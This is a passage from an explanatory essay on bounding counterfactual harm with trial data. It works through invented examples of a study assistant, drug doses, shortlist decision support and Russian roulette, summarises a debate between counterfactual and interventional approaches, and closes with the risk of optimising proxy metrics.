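share hurt = 0.18 − 0.224 × correlation,

and the pass rates allow correlations from about −0.53 to 0.80. An evaluator can therefore report how the answer varies instead of picking one value. Wu and Wang cite work arguing that a positive correlation is often reasonable. If we assume only that it isn't negative, the range narrows from 0–30% to 0–18%.

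**Rank preservation** applies to graded outcomes, such as exam scores. It is the assumption that every student keeps her place in the ranking, so someone who would get the median score without the assistant would also get the median score with it. A trial that records only scores can't refute this, because we can match any two sets of continuous scores rank by rank. But if students with jobs were mostly in the top half without the assistant and mostly in the bottom half with it, some of them must have changed places.

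**Fully specified equations** answer every counterfactual question. Chen and Du (2025), in *Exogenous Isomorphism for Counterfactual Identifiability*, study how much an analyst must assume to get these answers without knowing the equations exactly. In one class of models, the variables have a known causal order and each variable moves in a single direction as its own noise increases. They prove that, under further conditions, all such models that fit the data give the same counterfactual answers. For a single graded outcome, the assumption about noise amounts to rank preservation. Data can refute the equations' predictions about experiments, but usually not the way the equations link one person's outcomes under different treatments.

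### Separating what data can test from what analysts choose

The equations of a structural causal model can make it hard to see which parts the data support. De Lara (2025), in *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models*, proposes writing the model in two parts. The first gives the distribution of outcomes under each action, which experiments can test. The second specifies how the same person's outcomes under different actions are related, which the analyst chooses.

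De Lara illustrates the problem with an imaginary trial of different drug doses. Patients' health scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the average is 7.8 at dose 4 and 9.7 at dose 6. Alice took dose 4 and scored 5. De Lara gives three models that predict the same trial results. From their equations, we can calculate what Alice would have scored at dose 6 and the share of patients who would do worse at the higher dose.

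| How the two scores go together | Alice's score at dose 6 | Patients who do worse at dose 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Every patient keeps her rank | 6.9 | 0% |
| The ranking reverses | 12.6 | About 17% |
| The correlation is about 0.6 | 8.0 on average | About 1.5% |

The model in the first row sets a patient's score equal to the average for her dose plus personal noise, which is a common form in statistics. Because each patient's noise is the same at every dose, the model assumes rank preservation, even if the analyst chose the equation only because it was simple.

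In De Lara's procedure, the analyst first chooses standardised scores for each patient at every dose, including how closely the scores are correlated between doses. A function learned from the data then converts them into health scores with the right distribution at each dose. Changing the correlation changes the answer about Alice but doesn't change any prediction about the trial. The procedure assumes a known causal graph and no hidden common causes.

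This makes the choice visible but no more likely to be correct. De Lara calls the choice arbitrary and unfalsifiable, which is right for an analyst who has only the outcome distributions. Further recorded characteristics can sometimes rule out a choice, as with the refuted assumptions about students.

### An AI system that limits people to a shortlist

The design of an AI system can also supply some of the missing knowledge. Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, studied systems that help people classify images by giving them a shortlist of labels they must choose from. The shortlist can improve accuracy by removing wrong answers, but it harms a person's performance if she would have been right on her own and is wrong with the shortlist.

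Suppose people classify 100 images on their own, and we then check which labels the system would have offered.

| Answer without the system | Correct label on the shortlist | Correct label missing |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 75 | 2 |
| Wrong | 20 | 3 |

The system would certainly have caused harm in two cases, because nobody can choose a label that isn't on the list. This minimum of 2% holds without any assumption about how people think.

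The upper limit depends on what happens in the other 75 cases where the person was right. Straitouri and colleagues consider two assumptions:

- **Counterfactual monotonicity:** if a person would choose the correct label from a longer list, she would also choose it from a shorter list that still contains it. The harm is then exactly 2%. No experiment can verify this, because it compares two answers by the same person under otherwise identical conditions.
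- **Interventional monotonicity:** for each image, people are on average at least as accurate with a shorter list that still contains the correct label. Researchers can test this by giving different people different lists. It implies that people would make at most 20 errors on images whose correct label is on the list. In the worst case, all 20 would come from people who would have been right on their own, so the harm is between 2% and 22%.

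They used the stronger assumption in their main experiments. One dataset had 32,431 answers from 145 people working alone, and another had 194,407 answers from 2,751 people using shortlists. Each image had 16 possible labels, and the researchers had added noise to make the images harder to label. They used 10% of the data to choose how long the shortlists should be while limiting average harm to either 1% or 5%, then tested the result on the rest.

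The method usually kept harm below the limit, but it often ruled out safe settings. Every setting that restricted people's choices caused some harm. The most accurate settings exceeded the 1% limit, so a designer would have to give up some accuracy to meet it.

This approach lets designers estimate harm before anyone uses the system, from answers people gave without its help. In the main experiments, however, the guarantee depends on the untestable assumption. The method can also guarantee a limit on harm under the testable assumption, by keeping the upper bound below that limit, but Straitouri and colleagues found that the lower and upper bounds were often far apart. They also counted every wrong answer as equally harmful, which would be unsuitable for medical diagnosis.

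### Choosing which experiment to run next

If the range is too wide, evaluators may be able to narrow it with another experiment. *Optimal Experiments for Partial Causal Effect Identification* describes how to compare candidate experiments before running them. For each candidate, the method computes the widest range that could remain across all results compatible with the existing data. The best choice within the budget is the experiment that guarantees the greatest reduction in the range.

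In a small example, records of people's choices alone show that a treatment makes the difference between failure and success for between 0% and 60% of people. Running just one arm of a trial, either treatment or control, guarantees a range no wider than 50 percentage points. Running both guarantees a range no wider than 40 points, though it might be much narrower.

The method treats assumptions like experiments, assigning each a cost. The paper applies it to health data from 5,833 people to estimate how much physical activity reduces the risk of diabetes. Given the records and an assumed causal graph, physical activity could change the chance of avoiding diabetes by anywhere from −44.5 to +41.9 percentage points.

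| What the researchers would add | Cost | Guaranteed reduction in width |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people in whom activity would cause diabetes | 1 | 44 points |
| Diabetes rate if everyone were inactive | 2 | 36 points |
| Diabetes rate if everyone were active | 2 | 50 points |
| Share in whom activity would cause diabetes, and rate if everyone were active | 3 | 50 points |
| Share in whom activity would cause diabetes, and rate if everyone were inactive | 3 | 78 points |

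Making everyone active is the most informative single experiment. But once researchers know the share in the first row, making everyone inactive adds 34 points to the guaranteed reduction, while making everyone active adds only 6.

That share is counterfactual, so the researchers would have to assume it. Assuming that activity never causes diabetes narrows the range to +7.4 to +41.9 points. Because this assumption already rules out a negative effect, the positive range is weaker evidence that activity helps than it may appear. The costs in the table measure the burden on the analyst, not the risk that an assumption is false. It therefore makes sense to list assumptions separately from experiments, even if the computer handles them in the same way.

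The method also needs a correct causal graph and variables with a limited number of values, and the calculations can be slow. Simple checks of the graph reduce the work by eliminating useless experiments first. In tests on random graphs, they removed an average of 74% of candidate experiments.

### What an evaluator should report

An evaluator can sometimes work with a range instead of a single number. A useful report includes the range that the data support, any assumption that narrows it, and whether the decision would change within the range.

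In *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models*, Watson and Beckers (2026) show how this works for the drug that raises survival from 21% to 49%. They combine the trial with a different invented survey, in which 70% of patients take the drug. Survival is 40% among those patients and 47% among the rest. They use the decision rule from Richens and colleagues with λ = 2, which gives each death the drug causes three times the weight of each death it prevents. The rule recommends the drug if it kills fewer than 14% of patients.

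| Evidence and assumptions | Share killed by the drug | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Trial alone | 0% to 21% | Undecided |
| Trial and survey | 0% to 16% | Undecided |
| Trial, survey and stochastic monotonicity | 0% to 11.5% | Treat |
| Trial, survey and monotonicity | 0% | Treat |

Under stochastic monotonicity, the drug never lowers any patient's chance of survival, although luck still affects whether she survives. This assumption is weaker than monotonicity and leaves a range of 11.5 points, but it is enough to settle the decision. The same test of survival under free choice can refute it, but no data can confirm it.

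This approach, like the freshly sampled baselines for side effects, treats chance as separate in the actual and imagined cases, so some of the "harm" is only bad luck. Watson and Beckers point out that a harm penalty chosen for deterministic models is therefore stricter than intended here. An evaluator should say which definition of harm the number is based on, so that readers don't mistake bad luck for damage done by the drug.

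For the study assistant, suppose again that a regulator gives each student hurt twice the weight of each student helped. The share helped is always ten percentage points higher than the share hurt, so offering the assistant to everyone is worthwhile only if it hurts fewer than 10% of students. The trial alone shows only that the share hurt is between 0% and 30%, which is too wide a range to decide. If we assume monotonicity, the share is 0% and the assistant is worth offering, but if we assume independence, it is 18% and the assistant is not. Because the decision depends on the assumption, an evaluator who reported either number without stating its assumption would in effect be deciding for the regulator.

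The separate results for students with and without jobs answer the question without such an assumption. The assistant hurts at least 10% of all students, so offering it to everyone would at best bring no net benefit. Among students without jobs, it helps at least 40% and hurts at most 10%. Among those with jobs, the share it hurts is 20 percentage points larger than the share it helps. The regulator should therefore allow it only for students without jobs, whatever the true share of students hurt is between 10% and 30%.

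## Interventional substitutes and the dispute over them

Some statisticians think that doctors and evaluators should not base decisions on counterfactual quantities, even when the bounds on those quantities are carefully reported. They would compare actions by their expected outcomes, which a trial can estimate. Their opponents reply that this comparison ignores the difference between causing a death and failing to prevent one, which matters to many people.

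### The case for using expected outcomes alone

The statistician Philip Dawid argued in 2000 that causal inference does not need potential outcomes. He and Stephen Senn restate the argument in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*. In their view, it makes sense to say that a patient already has a definite outcome under each treatment only if the universe is deterministic. Even then, doctors would not have the information to predict those outcomes, so they would still have to work with probabilities.

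Models A and B of the study assistant illustrate the objection. If the company knows nothing that distinguishes one student from another, any policy it adopts leads to the same pass rate under model A as under model B. It could offer the assistant for years without finding out whether the assistant was hurting no students or 30% of them.

Dawid and Senn would treat a patient if people with the same known characteristics recover more often with the treatment than without it. No other rule that uses only those characteristics leads to more recoveries, so a rule that also tries to avoid counterfactual harm can at best lead to the same number of recoveries.

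*Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine* (Sarvet and Stensrud, 2023) draws the same conclusion for public policy. If the outcome is death, more people will generally die under a counterfactual rule than under an interventional one. The paper adds that patients almost never learn whether a treatment changed their outcome, so nobody can check directly whether the policy achieved its aim. Bounds alone may not determine which treatment to choose, because a decision-maker might minimise the largest possible regret or maximise the worst possible result, and these rules can recommend different treatments however much data there is.

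They also doubt that "do no harm" has a counterfactual meaning in medical practice. If two drugs do equally well in trials, a doctor meets the standard of care by prescribing either, even though each drug may kill some patients whom the other would have saved.

### Men and women in the drug example

The main example in the dispute is a hypothetical drug that Mueller and Pearl used to show why counterfactuals matter. The trial results were the same for men and women, but combining them with a survey showed that the drug would kill 21% of men and no women.

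In a rejoinder, Sarvet and Stensrud argue that ordinary averages reveal the same difference, provided that we count each patient's own preference as one of the known characteristics. The survival rates under three policies already suggest this:

| Policy | Men who survive | Women who survive |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody takes the drug | 21% | 21% |
| Everybody takes it | 49% | 49% |
| Each person chooses | 70% | 40% |

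Men do best when they choose for themselves, so the drug must be bad for some of those who avoid it. By subtraction, the drug raises the death rate by 70 percentage points among men who would avoid it and lowers the rate by 70 points among men who would choose it. Because every man who avoids the drug would die if he took it, we can calculate the 21% from averages alone.

Both sides would give the drug to every woman. They also agree about a man whose preference the doctor knows, since the drug can only help men who want it and only hurt those who don't.

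They may disagree about a man whose preference is unknown. The drug raises his chance of survival by 70 points if he is one of the 70% who would choose it and lowers it by 70 points otherwise, so on average it raises his chance by 0.7 × 70 − 0.3 × 70 = 28 points. Dawid and Senn would therefore treat him, and 49% of such men would survive. They contrast this with a rule that gives each death the drug causes three times the weight of each death it prevents. Per 100 men, the deaths caused count as 3 × 21 = 63 against 49 prevented, so under this rule the drug is withheld and only 21% survive. Dawid and Senn find it hard to see how this could be ethical.

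The two rules disagree only if the weight is above 49/21, or about 2.3. Mueller and Pearl call the 21% risk a serious cause for concern, but they do not propose withholding the drug from all men. They suggest looking for a marker that identifies the men it would kill. Giving the drug to all other men would raise survival to 70%. The men's own preferences already serve as such a marker, so letting them choose achieves the same 70%.

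Sarvet and Stensrud prove that the two kinds of analysis agree on whether the data show any harm. If a trial and a survey describe the same population, their data show that a treatment hurts somebody if and only if they show that it lowers the average outcome among people who would choose it or among people who would avoid it. This follows from the earlier counting argument, because the smallest share of a group that the treatment could have hurt is the fall in the group's success rate, or zero if the rate doesn't fall.

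The theorem does not cover harm that the data allow but don't establish, such as the 30% of students hurt in model B. That share would matter to a company deciding whether to look for its own marker. Perfect knowledge of who benefits could not raise the pass rate above 70% under model A, but would raise it to 100% under model B. The company can't determine from the trial which model is true, although any useful marker it found would show up as a difference in average effects.

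### Causing a death and failing to prevent one

Richens and colleagues defend counterfactuals with their example of two treatments that have the same 80% survival rate. Only one of the treatments kills patients who would otherwise have lived, but a rule based on expected survival scores them equally. They argue that the difference matters ethically because the disease causes the deaths in one case and the doctor causes them in the other.

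The objection about extra deaths doesn't apply here, because choosing the treatment that never kills doesn't lead to any. But suppose treatment 2 cured 81% of patients and killed 19%. The formula of Richens and colleagues would still favour treatment 1 for any harm penalty λ above about 0.1, even though one more patient per hundred would die. Both sides would still choose treatment 2 over no treatment unless λ were much higher.

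The objection that nobody can test the difference is stronger. The doctors' preference has to come from knowledge of how the treatments work, not from trials. A doctor may be able to tell that a patient died of an allergic reaction, but not whether she would have survived the disease.

Mueller and Pearl also imagine that their other drug, which left the death rate at 10%, relieves pain. If it affects nobody's survival, both sides agree that patients should take it. If it saves 10% of patients and kills another 10%, Mueller and Pearl expect those who don't urgently need pain relief to refuse it. But a patient who can't tell which group she belongs to has a 10% risk of death whether or not she takes the drug. Refusing makes sense only if she minds being killed by the drug more than dying of the disease. She may well feel this way, but a trial couldn't establish whether she should.

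The law is harder to describe in terms of expected outcomes alone. Sarvet and Stensrud suggest that courts hold a doctor liable only if it was certain at the time that the patient would die with the treatment and live without it. If so, courts would need only the probability of death with the treatment and the probability of death without it. But under the usual civil standard, "more likely than not", Ruth's claim against the lender depends on the probability of necessity.

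Dawid and Senn's argument is about choosing a treatment, not assigning responsibility afterwards, which Dawid has treated elsewhere as a separate problem.

### Can a preference about counterfactuals be consistent?

Critics also say that caring about counterfactuals leads to absurd choices. Gelman and Mikhaeil (2024), in *Russian roulette*, imagine someone who must play the game with one of two guns. The default gun has a bullet in one of six chambers, and the other gun is safer, with a bullet in one of seven. Suppose a death caused by switching guns counts twice as much as a death prevented. If the two spins are independent, switching saves 1/6 × 6/7 = 6/42 of players and kills 5/6 × 1/7 = 5/42. The deaths caused count as 10/42 against 6/42 prevented, so under this rule the player should keep the more dangerous gun.

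This result depends on the coupling. If switching never killed anyone who would have survived the default gun, it would save 1/42 of players, and the rule would recommend it. The two sides also agree if the second gun is much safer. If it had a bullet in one of a hundred chambers and the spins were independent, switching would save 16.5% of players and kill 0.8%.

Gelman and Mikhaeil propose calculating each person's chance of survival before deciding whether an action hurts her. Switching raises every player's chance from 5/6 to 6/7, so it hurts nobody. They keep the asymmetry for cases where people really differ. For example, one snakebite antidote might fail in the 1/6 of people with a certain genetic condition, and another in the 1/7 with an unrelated condition. The survival rates are the same as in roulette, but switching antidotes would take a cure away from a particular kind of person,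 so under the asymmetric rule it would still be better not to switch.

*Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* (2025) offers a similar compromise between Pearl and Dawid by keeping counterfactuals but dropping the assumption that everything is determined in advance.

Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, defend the original approach using the theory of rational choice that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944. The theory has four conditions:

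- A person can compare any two options.
- Her preferences don't go round in a circle.
- Mixing both options with the same third option, in the same proportions, doesn't reverse her preference.
- Small enough changes in probability don't reverse it either.

Koch and colleagues apply these conditions to options described by both what actually happened and what every other action would have led to. They prove that preferences meet all four conditions if and only if they maximise the expected value of some counterfactual utility. The proof applies the 1944 theorem to these longer descriptions. It shows that a person can care about counterfactuals consistently, without showing that people should care about them.

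They then add further conditions to find out what separates the two sides.

| Further condition | What the person ignores | Resulting utility |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual outcomes are irrelevant | What other actions would have led to | Depends only on the action and what happened |
| Counterfactual correlation is irrelevant | How outcomes under different actions combine in one person | A sum in which each term uses one potential outcome |
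| Neither | Nothing | Any counterfactual utility |

Dawid and Senn in effect accept the first condition. Someone who accepts only the second can still care about what might have happened, and by Koch and Imai's additivity theorem, a trial provides enough information to apply her preferences.

Koch and colleagues also answer Sawant and Stensrud's tuberculosis example, in which pairwise comparisons rank three treatments in a circle. A clinic that scores all three treatments together, with one utility, gets an ordinary ranking. But the choice between two options can then depend on a third, which critics may find as strange as the circle. In one of their examples, a guaranteed success ranks above a coin toss if a third option would have worked 25% of the time, but below it if the third option would have worked 75% of the time.

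They reply to the roulette example that a choice based on the same numbers can look reasonable in another setting. Suppose 83% of arrested people would avoid rearrest if released, 86% would under cash bail, and the two outcomes are independent. Bail then prevents rearrest for 14% of people and causes it for 12%, and a judge might prefer release because she gives more weight to harm caused by the state. But Koch and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary utility function can also favour the option with the lower success rate, if the other option is burdensome enough. The judge could therefore justify release by citing the burden of bail, without using counterfactuals.

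They have a better objection to Gelman and Mikhaeil's remedy, which is that it requires a further choice that the original preferences don't settle. We can write the roulette rule as either a comparison of the two outcomes or a product of them. Both versions agree when each outcome is life or death, but if we insert survival probabilities instead, the comparison favors switching guns and the product does not.

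Some experimental evidence suggests that people's choices don't fit the simplest ordinary utilities. Koch and colleagues cite experiments in which most people preferred a certain $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000, but preferred a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. The second pair of chances is the first pair divided by four, so no utility that depends only on the money received can explain both choices. A utility that includes regret can explain them, although economists have proposed other explanations. Because the experiments only measure how people choose, they aren't evidence of how a hospital should choose.

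### What each substitute leaves out

Evaluators who want a counterfactual quantity often have only trial data. They can instead use a related quantity that the data determine, if they know what this substitute leaves out.

| Instead of | Evaluators can use | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to an individual | The average effect among people with the same recorded characteristics | A trial with enough people in each group |
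| Natural direct and indirect effects | Controlled or separable effects | Control over the intermediate variables, or a way to split the action into parts |
| Harm that depends on two outcomes of the same person | Additive regret | The success rate of each option |
| Damage done in a particular run | A penalty on the change in expected value | Trials or a simulator, with and without the action |

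**Subgroup effects** can miss harm within a group. The study assistant greatly helps students without jobs on average, but may hurt up to 10% of them. Evaluators can get closer to individual effects when they can repeat a treatment on the same person, which they can't do with a bankruptcy or a final exam. Dawid and Senn describe a study in which volunteers took two versions of a drug in a repeated crossover. The researchers found no evidence that the difference between the versions varied from person to person, and the average for all volunteers was a better guide than each volunteer's own results.

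A **controlled direct effect** is the effect of changing one variable while holding the intermediate variables at chosen values. In the hiring example, an auditor could give all applications the same hobby and degree, change only the applicant's sex, and find the 10-point penalty for women. But suppose the software instead took 20 points from women with mechanical hobbies and nothing from other women. The controlled effect would be −20 points if every application listed such a hobby and zero if none did. The natural direct effect would be −12 points, because 60% of men have mechanical hobbies. Like a name swap, a controlled effect also misses anything women lose through the hobby itself.

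**Separable effects** split an action into parts that work along different routes and could, at least in principle, be set separately. An applicant's sex affects her education and hobbies, but the software gets her sex only from an entry on the form. An auditor can take men's applications, change that one entry to "woman" and measure the offer rate. It falls from 52% to 42%. This 10-point drop matches the natural direct effect, but measuring it doesn't require anyone to imagine the same man living as a woman.

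This approach works only if each part affects the outcome only through its own route. Forbidding the shop's chatbot to lie about stock doesn't meet this condition if it also changes the rest of the conversation. Separable effects don't solve the career-break example either, because the routes through the CV and the reference letter split only after the applicant has decided whether to take a break.

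**Additive regret**, which Koch and Imai use in their bail example, penalises an intervention that turns out to be unnecessary. For the study assistant, it would penalise giving the assistant to anyone who would have passed without it, which is 60% of students under both models. The penalty is the same even though all of these students still pass under model A, while under model B the assistant causes half of them to fail.

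Expected-value penalties for side effects miss damage that an action moves from one situation to another. For example, the penalty was zero when the robot moved the vase just before the tremor, although the move broke the vase in half of all runs.

### When a substitute becomes the target

These omissions matter more when developers train a system to improve its score on the substitute, or release it once that score reaches a set threshold. Suppose the company compares two versions of its study assistant and keeps the one with the higher pass rate. The company cannot see the last two rows.

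| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Pass without the assistant | 60% | 60% |
| Pass with it | 70% | 71% |
| Helped | 10% | 40% |
| Hurt | 0% | 29% |

The company would choose version 2, which raises the average by one point and hurts 29% of students. The company's trial would have given the same results if version 2 had helped 11% of students and hurt none.

Adding a harm penalty doesn't necessarily solve this. If the company penalises the largest share of people each version could be hurting, version 2 still scores better, because its upper limit is 29% and version 1's is 30%. If the company assumes monotonicity, it estimates zero harm for both versions, so training on that estimate would not discourage the system from hurting people.

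A very high pass rate limits how many students the assistant can hurt, because it can only have hurt those who fail with it. If 95% pass, it hurts at most 5%. The company could also require that no recorded group do worse on average with the assistant than without it. This would have caught the harm to students with jobs, but it would miss harm spread evenly across the groups.

Arithmetic alone proves that a system can improve the average outcome while hurting more people, and that a trial may not reveal this. Richens and colleagues prove a stronger result, that under certain conditions any objective based only on realised outcomes allows needless harm after some change in the environment. Neither result shows how often training produces such systems. The examples of the drug trial, the tuberculosis patients and the roulette players are all invented. Richens and colleagues also study drug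 doses using a model fitted to real trials, but their estimates of harm depend on an untested coupling.

Ordinary trials usually can't settle how common the problem is, because they give only a range for the number of people hurt. But if the old and new versions of a model are deterministic, developers can run both on the same questions and count how many only the old version answers correctly. They could then set a limit on that number as well as a target for average accuracy, although the count would not show how many users the new mistakes had hurt.
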